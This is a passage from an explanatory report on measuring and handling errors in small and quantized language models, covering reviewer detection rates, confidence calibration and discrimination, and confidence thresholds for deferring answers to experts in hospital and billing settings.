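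The overlap between two physicians' error lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reports 12 errors, the other reports 10, and six appear on both lists. The second physician found half of the first's 12 errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Her 10 would then be about half of the total, so the estimate is 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together the physicians found 16, so about four remain. The method needs no planted errors, but it assumes that the physicians work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

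Having two physicians read everything doubles the cost. If the hospital can't afford that, it should at least use a second reader for topics where a missed error could cause severe harm, such as transplants and high-risk medicines. The second reader shouldn't see the first reader's notes beforehand, since they could influence her as a model's answer would.

### Confident wording and fluent small models

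Readers tend to trust text that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) demonstrated this with crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave several models hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. One group of workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error.

The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, but the workers reported more. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because in another part of the study workers recognised an answer to the wrong question as the worse of two more than 97% of the time.

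These workers were not domain experts, and later work has not settled whether experts react the same way. NEJM Clinician describes the Pakistani trial as a test of a "fluency trap", but the researchers varied whether the advice was right, not how fluent it was. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent, assured language on clinicians plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A hospital could test this by planting the same wrong dose in a confidently worded draft and a hesitantly worded one, then giving them to different reviewers.

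If experts do rely on fluency, smaller models pose a particular problem, because compression can damage a model's knowledge while leaving its sentences intact. The 2-bit Granite build, for example, kept using rare words that it could no longer define. A reviewer who treats clumsy writing as a sign of trouble gets no warning of such errors, so she has to know the right answer or look it up in the record. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) quotes Sarah Preum of Dartmouth: "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Her team studied large models and three smaller ones, and the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that the drafts often lacked relevant follow-up questions.

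Missed errors could distort the comparison between two models. Suppose reviewers report 12 errors for each model, but they catch 75% of the reference model's errors and only 50% of the smaller model's, which are subtler. The reference model then made an estimated 16 errors and the smaller model 24. The hospital should therefore measure the detection rate separately for each model, using planted errors that resemble that model's real errors.

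A smaller model's errors aren't always hard to detect. The physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues mostly agreed on which of Gemma 3 4B's answers were wrong, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only slightly lower than for the larger Gemma. But they were marking short answers with the correct answer shown beside each one. For a long discharge summary, the nearest equivalent is to check each dose, diagnosis and appointment against the record instead of judging the text as a whole.

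### Fatigue and rare errors

Checking hundreds of mostly correct drafts is tiring and monotonous. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though four of the 18 (22%) contained a serious error. That rate is about ten times the 2.1% in the hospital example, so reviewers who find errors as rarely as that may become even less alert. This remains a hypothesis because the study didn't measure how attention changed over time.

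The hospital can test whether detection falls during a session by presenting cases in random order and spreading planted errors evenly over each session. Suppose its reviewers together find 56 of 80 planted errors in the first hour and 40 of 80 in the third. A drop from 70% to 50% would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the hospital should shorten the sessions. It should also rotate reviewers between types of case and between reviewing and other work. None of these studies tested rotation, but the hospital can check whether its own detection rate improves.

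### Users who stop seeing the gap

People who use a model every day learn what it does badly and stop asking it to do those things. This hides these gaps from anyone who judges the model by complaints or usage logs.

Suppose a department gives a model 200 tasks a week. Twenty involve complicated tables, and the model fails at half of those. It also fails at 5% of the other 180, for a total of 19 failures, or 9.5%. After a month, the staff do 18 of the 20 table tasks themselves. The model now gets 182 tasks and fails at about 10, or 5.5%. Its recorded failure rate has fallen by more than a third, even though the model has not improved.

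There is some evidence that people select which tasks they do with AI and which of its outputs they use. Some developers told METR that they now took on different kinds of tasks that suited AI's strengths. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts for patient messages. If reviewers had examined only the drafts that staff used, they could have missed the worst ones. However, the software also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, so an unused draft wasn't necessarily bad.

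The hospital should therefore draw its test cases from all discharges, including those where physicians ignored the model or wrote the summary themselves. It can also ask staff which tasks they no longer give the model and test it on those again. Rotating in physicians from other wards also helps, because they haven't yet learned what to avoid.

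## Does a smaller model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Experts would miss fewer errors if the model could flag its doubtful answers. Small models do this badly when asked how sure they are, because they usually give a confidence of at least 80% whether the answer is right or wrong. The probabilities that a model computes while answering can be a better indication of whether the answer is right. In one comparison, the probabilities from a 3-billion-parameter model were about as informative as GPT-4.1's. Most of the evidence comes from test questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well a confidence score would work on a hospital's or a law firm's documents.

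### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. To measure how far a model is from this, testers usually sort its answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.24 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 24 percentage points on average.

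Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right:

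| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 70% each | 95% each |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% each | 95%, 90%, 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is 70% and it is right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the three wrong answers. Model B's average confidence of 94% is far too high, yet rechecking the two answers with the lowest confidence would find two of its three errors. Its AUROC compares the confidence of right and wrong answers across all 21 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 14 pairs and ties in seven. With ties counting as half, the AUROC is (14 + 3.5) / 21 = 0.83.

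Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report both calibration and discrimination in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* because a reviewer can use good calibration to estimate how many answers in a set are wrong and good discrimination to help find them.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

There are three common signals of a model's confidence:

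- *Stated confidence.* The user asks the model for a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works in any chat window.
- *The probability of "true".* The user asks the model whether its own answer is correct, and a program reads the probability the model gives to "true" or "yes" as the next token. If "yes" gets 0.45 and "no" gets 0.15, the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.
- *Agreement between samples.* The user asks the same question several times with the usual randomness on, and counts how often the answers match.

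A program can also use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer itself, which saves asking a second question. Many hosted services don't provide token probabilities, but an organisation that runs a model on its own hardware can read them.

Researchers first studied these signals mainly in large models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method of reading off the probability a model assigns to "true", according to *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026). Tian and colleagues (2023) then found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

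In strong hosted models, stated confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further answers had 0.765 and 0.790. Agreement did worse partly because a model can repeat the same mistake. All three further answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

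With so few errors, these figures are imprecise. They also depend on how the user asks for a confidence score. When Meyer and colleagues reworded that request without changing the answer, 4 to 9% of scores crossed a threshold of 80%.

### Stated confidence in eleven small models

The results for small models are much weaker. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score. The models ran on a laptop in Ollama's default quantized builds, the kind many people download. The tests were ARC-Challenge, with 1,271 school science questions, and TruthfulQA, with 617 questions about common misconceptions.

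The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models and the largest Gemma 3 model:

| Model | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
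| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

For every model on both tests, the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as chance. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655, at which a wrong answer would still get higher confidence than a right one in about a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, counting half of the ties.

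Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509 (95% interval roughly 0.46 to 0.56, based on about 137 errors). Its confidence was almost no help in identifying the one in nine answers that were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC was 0.640, so a model's discrimination on one task is weak evidence of its discrimination on another.

Shen also reworded the request for three of the models on TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by at most four points, and the AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.58. The low AUROC values are therefore unlikely to come from the wording of a single prompt, though both tests are multiple-choice.

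### Why larger models look better calibrated

In Shen's results, calibration mostly improves with model size, mainly because accuracy rises towards a confidence level that hardly changes. This can happen without confidence becoming any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.60 if it is right 30% of the time and 0.02 if it is right 88% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because every answer gets the same confidence.

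A model's calibration gets worse when it moves to harder questions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.8% of the science questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.023. On TruthfulQA it answered 78.5% correctly, and the error rose to 0.129. An organisation that checks calibration only on easy questions will therefore overestimate how well calibrated the model is on hard ones.

Differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in ECE. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate in science than Qwen2.5-1.5B but had a slightly higher ECE, so its stated confidence must have been even higher. Discrimination also improved somewhat with size within the Qwen family. Rescaling can correct confidence that is too high, but Shen proves that it can't improve discrimination if it keeps the answers in the same order.

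Newer models' confidence is also concentrated at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer each mathematics question ten times. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for good calibration, which lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. On two tests of different difficulty, the trained model's accuracy differed by 39.1%, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

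It worked better to train the model first on examples with more varied confidence. Each example's target confidence is the average of the share of attempts in which the original model solved the question and a score for this particular answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solved a question in 30 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a target of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and a wrong one gets (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. This first step improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods tested. Overconfidence is thus partly a result of training, and developers can reduce it, but a buyer can't assume that they have.

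### Stated confidence against token probabilities

A small model may write that it is very sure even when its token probabilities are spread over several answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token-level confidence on the same answers in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit published in May 2026. Five models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and then stated their confidence. Token-level confidence was the probability the model gave the letter it chose.

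| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probability. The contrast is clearest in Llama-3.2-3B. Its token probabilities were fairly close to its accuracy, so a program could have used them to flag that most of its answers were probably wrong, even though its stated confidence suggested that most were probably right.

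On four easier tests, the difference between the two signals was usually small or favoured stated confidence. So stated confidence was most misleading on the questions the models found hardest, where a capability gap is most likely. However, the comparison concerns calibration and doesn't show which signal is better at identifying individual errors.

Confidence measured from token probabilities also depends on which tokens the program counts. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its confidence in B is 0.30 if the program counts all tokens, and 0.75 if it counts only letters. Switching between these definitions changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. That is more than the token-level ECE of Llama or Mistral in the table, which counts only letters.

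Sometimes a model states no usable confidence. With one wording of the questions, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number for fewer than 5% of its answers on three of the five tests. If a program silently drops the other answers, the calibration it reports will cover only a small and possibly unrepresentative set.

### A 3-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1

Kapikiran and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about small models. They tested Ministral-3-3B, three other open models with up to 120 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The models answered in free text, and an LLM judge compared their answers with the reference answers.

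The researchers calculated confidence in nine ways. One was the probability of "yes" when the model judged a single answer. Two used the token probabilities of the answer itself. The other six had the model write four answers and then choose between them, judge them or both. These are the results for the largest and smallest models, with accuracy taken from the single-answer method:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability of "yes" | AUROC, best of nine methods |
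|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Ministral-3-3B | 36% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 | 56% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | Ministral-3-3B | 35% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MedMCQA | GPT-4.1 | 42% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | Ministral-3-3B | 20% | 0.65 | 0.74 |

GPT-4.1 was much more accurate on all three tests, but the small model was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on the academic and medical questions. The small model was clearly worse at this on TruthfulQA. The other models showed no consistent trend with size either. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probability of "yes" was no better than chance on any of the tests, and the token probabilities of its answers worked best.

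The scores in the best-of-nine column are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best method for each model on the same questions they used to measure it. An organisation has to choose its method before it sees new questions. With the single-answer method, the two models scored almost the same on the medical questions, at 0.64 and 0.65.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies measured confidence differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether small models can judge their own answers. Shen used the confidence number the model writes, while Kapikiran and colleagues used token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which both studies used, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 for Shen's three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the other study, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.57 for Ministral-3-3B and 0.71 for Gemma-4-E4B,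 which has about 4 billion effective parameters. These results fit the idea that token probabilities carry more information than stated confidence, although the two models in the second study are also newer.

The tasks also differed, since Shen's models chose from a list of options while the models in the other study had to answer without one. A model that gets only one medical question in five right may make many of its errors on questions where it has almost no relevant knowledge, and these could be easier to recognise than a wrong choice between plausible options. Neither study tested this explanation.

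Kapikiran and colleagues write that calibration stays stable as models shrink, but they mean discrimination, because their "Calibration-AUC" is the AUROC. They don't report the ECE, the measure that improved most clearly with size in Shen's study. A small model can therefore be badly overconfident and still rank its answers about as well as a large one.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same science benchmark as Shen. The probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.579 for stated confidence in Shen's study. These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't settle which signal is better. Phalod's program picked the model's answers by a weaker rule, the average token probability of each option's text. Only 60% of these answers were right, compared with 88% when Shen let the model choose a letter. The model could probably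 recognise many of the extra errors as soon as it was asked about them, which would make the probability of "true" look more reliable in Phalod's study.

Phalod's other results are less encouraging. On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC was 0.667. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama scored 0.363, which means it tended to give "true" a higher probability for wrong answers than for right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewording the follow-up question about its answer changed the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. In several cases, the total token probability of the chosen answer worked better, and it doesn't require a follow-up question.

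### Good discrimination doesn't make up for low accuracy

Ministral-3-3B's best result was an AUROC of 0.74 on medical questions, but it answered only about 20% of them correctly. If it answered 1,000 such questions and a clinic kept only the 100 answers with the highest confidence, about 48 of those 100 would still be wrong. This estimate assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

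GPT-4.1 had a lower AUROC on these questions (0.67 with its best method), but 45% of its answers were right. Under the same assumptions, about 71 of its 100 most confident answers would be right. The small model is better at ranking its answers, but far fewer of them are right. An organisation comparing two models therefore needs to consider both accuracy and discrimination.

### What quantization does to confidence

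Moderate quantization seems to change a model's confidence only a little. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compared older models before and after 4-bit quantization. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the average probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the correct answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 61.1% to 59.7%. Both models were about 95% confident in their wrong answers before and after quantization.

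Calibration error generally rose. For LLaMA-7B on this test, it rose by about 10% of its original value. Confidence shifted most on questions where the original model had been unsure. This agrees with Dutta and colleagues' finding that quantization mostly changes answers that had only a small lead over the second choice.

Later studies also found modest effects. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both the ECE and the AUROC got slightly worse in quantized Qwen3 models, more noticeably in the smaller ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B at 5 and 16 bits on the same 3,000 trivia questions and used the average token probability of each answer as its confidence. These are the AUROC values:

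| Subject | 5-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The subjects stayed in the same order, and no value changed by more than 0.04. With 581 to 956 questions per subject, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

Cacioli also computed the M-ratio, which adjusts for how hard the questions are for the model. By that measure, arts went from the worst subject at 5 bits to the best at 16. Cacioli attributes the reversal to the adjustment, because the model's ability to separate right from wrong answers had barely changed. He found the reversal after trying to improve the model's weakest subject. An earlier study at 5 bits, with other questions, had ranked science lowest by the M-ratio, so he trained the model on science and tested it at 16 bits, but found no measurable improvement.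 He attributes this to the change from 5 to 16 bits, but on the 3,000 questions science ranked first of the four subjects even at 5 bits, so the choice of questions may also matter. A team that wants to know where a quantized model's confidence is unreliable should therefore test the same file it will use, on its own kind of questions.

Quantization can even improve calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports this for some models that match images with text, and suggests that rounding noise reduces their overconfidence. Calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected data but tended to get worse in those trained on noisy web data.

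Proskurina and colleagues and Cacioli tested models at 4 and 5 bits, not the 2-bit builds in which Singh and colleagues found heavy losses of rare words. The 2-bit Granite build gave a confident but wrong answer about "dirge", which suggests that a model may lose knowledge without sounding less sure, though one answer can't show how often that happens.

### Forecasting success before trying

Before spending time and money on a longer task, a user may want to know whether the model can do it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models overestimated how many tasks they would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks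 they would solve, except among the Claude models.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs, one after another, which it could accept or decline. It gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half, and it saw the results of those it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half and began to earn money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. After repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

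The most direct comparison of small and large models comes from Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*. They tested two models with 9 billion parameters and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, on tasks that require working at a computer's command line. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The forecasts below are the actual success rates plus the overestimates that the researchers report:

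| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |

On the easier TBLite tasks, the three models' forecasts were within 9 points of each other, while their success rates were 31 points apart. As in Shen's study, the larger model looked better calibrated mainly because it succeeded more often. On the harder tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

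On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance that they would succeed. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A manager who compared only the predictions would have seen no reason to choose GLM-5.2, the larger model.

Judging finished work was also harder for the small models. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the most promising of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each TBLite task. A random pick would succeed 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge's pick 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was. A reference model, if available, may therefore check the smaller model's work better than the smaller model can, though a comparison with one large model can't establish this in general.

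### Asking a model about its own gaps

If the hospital asks its 4-bit model which kinds of discharge summary it writes badly, the model will probably produce a sensible-looking list, perhaps with rare diseases and complicated medication. None of these studies tested such an open question, only questions about one answer or one task at a time. Small models often got even those wrong, so there is little reason to trust a general list. Developers also round a quantized model's weights after training, so its training could not have taught it what the rounding would damage.

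The hospital can use the cases it has already reviewed to test whether the model's confidence is lower where it makes more errors. It prompts the model for a confidence figure for each draft and averages the figures by type of stay. Suppose the average is 90% for short, routine stays and 88% for transplants. The reviewers found serious errors in about 1% of the routine stays and 10% of the transplants. A two-point drop in confidence would not have led anyone to look at the transplants, so the hospital would learn that it can't use these figures to find weak areas.

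A single confidence score is also too coarse for a whole discharge summary, since a draft can have a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose. Asking for confidence in each fact is more useful but may not flag every error. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims and give its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, and the model gave one of them a confidence of at least 90%.

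Comparing repeated drafts is another possible check. If five drafts from the same record give two different doses of warfarin, someone should look up the dose. The dose may still be wrong even if all five drafts give the same one, because the model can misread the record the same way each time.

Testing any of these signals requires a sample with enough errors. The hospital's reviewers found 13 serious errors in 300 drafts by the smaller model. If a signal's AUROC on these drafts were 0.70, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.56 to 0.84, so the signal could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good. Adding cases of the riskier types would narrow the interval faster than adding routine ones.

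The physicians' verdicts must also be right, because a correct draft marked wrong will look like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked the errors in their trivia test by hand and found seven correct answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these made the models look substantially better calibrated. The hospital should therefore have a second physician check the errors the model made with high confidence before concluding that the model's confidence is unreliable.

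## Can a model's stated confidence decide which answers an expert checks?

When a model produces thousands of answers a week, an organisation may want its experts to check only those the model is unsure about. This rarely works well with small models. Shen evaluated eleven of them on two tests and found a safe confidence threshold for only three of the 22 combinations. In two of those three, the threshold let nearly every answer through. Even with a good threshold, experts won't see the model's confident errors unless they also check a random sample of confident answers.

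### Thresholds, coverage and risk

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of accepting the model's answer. Under the simplest rule, the organisation releases answers with confidence at or above a threshold, and an expert checks the rest. Coverage is the share of answers released, and risk is the share of released answers that are wrong.

Suppose a hospital's billing office has a small model assign codes to 1,000 records a week, and 200 of the codes are wrong:

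| Threshold | Released | Wrong among released | Coverage | Risk | Left for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 80% | 700 | 105 | 70% | 15% | 300 |
| 90% | 400 | 40 | 40% | 10% | 600 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% lowers the risk by five points but doubles the experts' work. These invented figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65, roughly the best that Shen measured for stated confidence.

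A better confidence signal helps, but deferral still takes a lot of expert time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85 are typical for factual questions. In one of its examples, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the model's correct answers. In the billing office, experts would have to check those answers rather than discard them.

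### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration replaces a model's overconfident scores with more realistic ones, using a formula fitted to answers people have already marked. Shen proves that if the formula keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, it can't improve the trade-off between coverage and risk.

A threshold releases the answers with the highest confidence, and a formula that adjusts the confidences without reordering them doesn't change which answers those are. Suppose the formula turns confidences of 95%, 90% and 80% into 75%, 60% and 40%. A threshold of 60% now releases the same answers that a threshold of 90% released before, including the same errors. The new numbers are easier to interpret, though, because about 60% of the answers with a confidence of 60% should be right.

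For example, Qwen2.5-14B gave a wrong answer to a TruthfulQA legal question about domestic violence, with a stated confidence of 90%. Recalibration lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the answer would have gone to an expert.

Some recalibration methods leave fewer places to put a threshold. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps and gives every answer on a step the same confidence, which reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

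Temperature scaling keeps all the levels but can't correct extreme overconfidence. It divides a transformed version of the confidence c by a number T, then reverses the transformation:

new confidence = σ( log( c / (1 − c) ) / T ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a confidence of 90%, the logarithm of the odds is 2.20. Dividing it by T = 2 gives 1.10, which corresponds to a confidence of 75%. With T = 10 the confidence is 55.5%, and with T = 100 it is 50.5%. It never falls to 50%, because dividing a positive number by any positive T gives a positive number.

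If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, temperature scaling leaves it overconfident. Even after scaling, its expected calibration error must be greater than 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so its calibration error could not fall below 0.276, and the best temperature brought it to 0.283. The same thing happened in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test.

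Platt scaling avoids this problem because it also adds or subtracts a constant. Subtracting 3.3 from 2.20 gives −1.10, which corresponds to 25%. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But this model was right only about a quarter of the time, and its AUROC was 0.516. Its recalibrated confidence gives an expert a fair idea of how often it is wrong, but barely helps them find the answers that are right.

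### An upper limit on the error rate

Shen's third result shows how a sample of marked answers can give an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the billing office fixes a threshold of 90% in advance, and experts then mark 29 randomly chosen codes above it. All 29 are right. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of this would be

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

This is below 5%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%. With 28 codes the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's review of 300 discharge summaries, which found no serious error.

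An office that tries several thresholds and keeps the best one needs more evidence because one may look safe by luck. With 20 thresholds, Shen's method divides the permitted 5% by 20, leaving 0.25% for each. Supporting the same 10% limit then requires 57 correct answers in a row, since 0.9⁵⁷ is just under 0.0025. Twenty is realistic because it is about the average number of confidence levels in the study.

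Errors in the sample increase the number of marked answers needed. With one error, a threshold fixed in advance needs 46 instead of 29. Shen marked 200 answers for each model and test. If a threshold chosen from 20 candidates releases all 200 answers, at most 8 can be wrong to meet a 10% limit, or 24 to meet a 20% limit.

No combination passed at 10%. Even the most accurate one had an error rate of 8.2% on the test questions, which would mean about 16 errors in 200. These three passed at 20%:

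| Model and test | Error rate of all answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On the science questions, the two models were accurate enough to pass with almost no answers deferred to experts, so their confidence contributed little. Confidence made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where the threshold let 269 of 617 answers through unchecked, about 38 of them wrong. Experts would have had to check the other 348, which contained about 95 errors.

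The method can also reject a model that would have met the limit. Gemma3-12B got 10.8% of the science questions wrong, but none of its thresholds passed when the limit was 20%. A larger marked sample would make such rejections less likely. A hospital would probably want a limit far below 10%, which would also require a larger sample.

### Using a threshold on different work

The limit applies only if new cases come from the same mix as the marked sample. Shen tested what happens otherwise by choosing thresholds for a 20% risk on the science questions and using them on TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results after temperature scaling fitted separately to each test:

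| Model | Coverage | Risk | Coverage, recalibrated | Risk, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the limit. Recalibration nearly solved the problem for Gemma3-12B, whose confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.640), but it did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose AUROC was 0.519.

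A less drastic change can also push the risk over the limit. Suppose 5% of the billing office's released codes for outpatient visits are wrong, as are 25% of those for surgery. If surgery accounts for 10% of released codes, the risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the hospital opens a surgical wing and surgery's share rises to 40%, the risk becomes 13%, which exceeds a 10% limit even though the model and its threshold haven't changed. The office may not be able to detect this from the confidence scores, so it needs newly marked answers.

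The office also needs a new sample if it changes the model, its quantization or its instructions. The request for a confidence score has to stay the same too, because Meyer and colleagues found that rewording it can move answers across the threshold.

### Confident errors that experts never see

With the 90% threshold, the billing experts check 600 codes a week and can correct the 160 errors among them. They never see the 400 released codes, 40 of which are wrong. If the model began to misuse a new code while remaining confident, those 40 errors could become 80 without any change in the codes the experts check.

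Compression may remove knowledge without making the model less confident, as in the 2-bit Granite build's wrong definition of "dirge". An office that looks for gaps only in the answers its experts correct will miss these cases, and so will any automatic tests it builds from those corrections.

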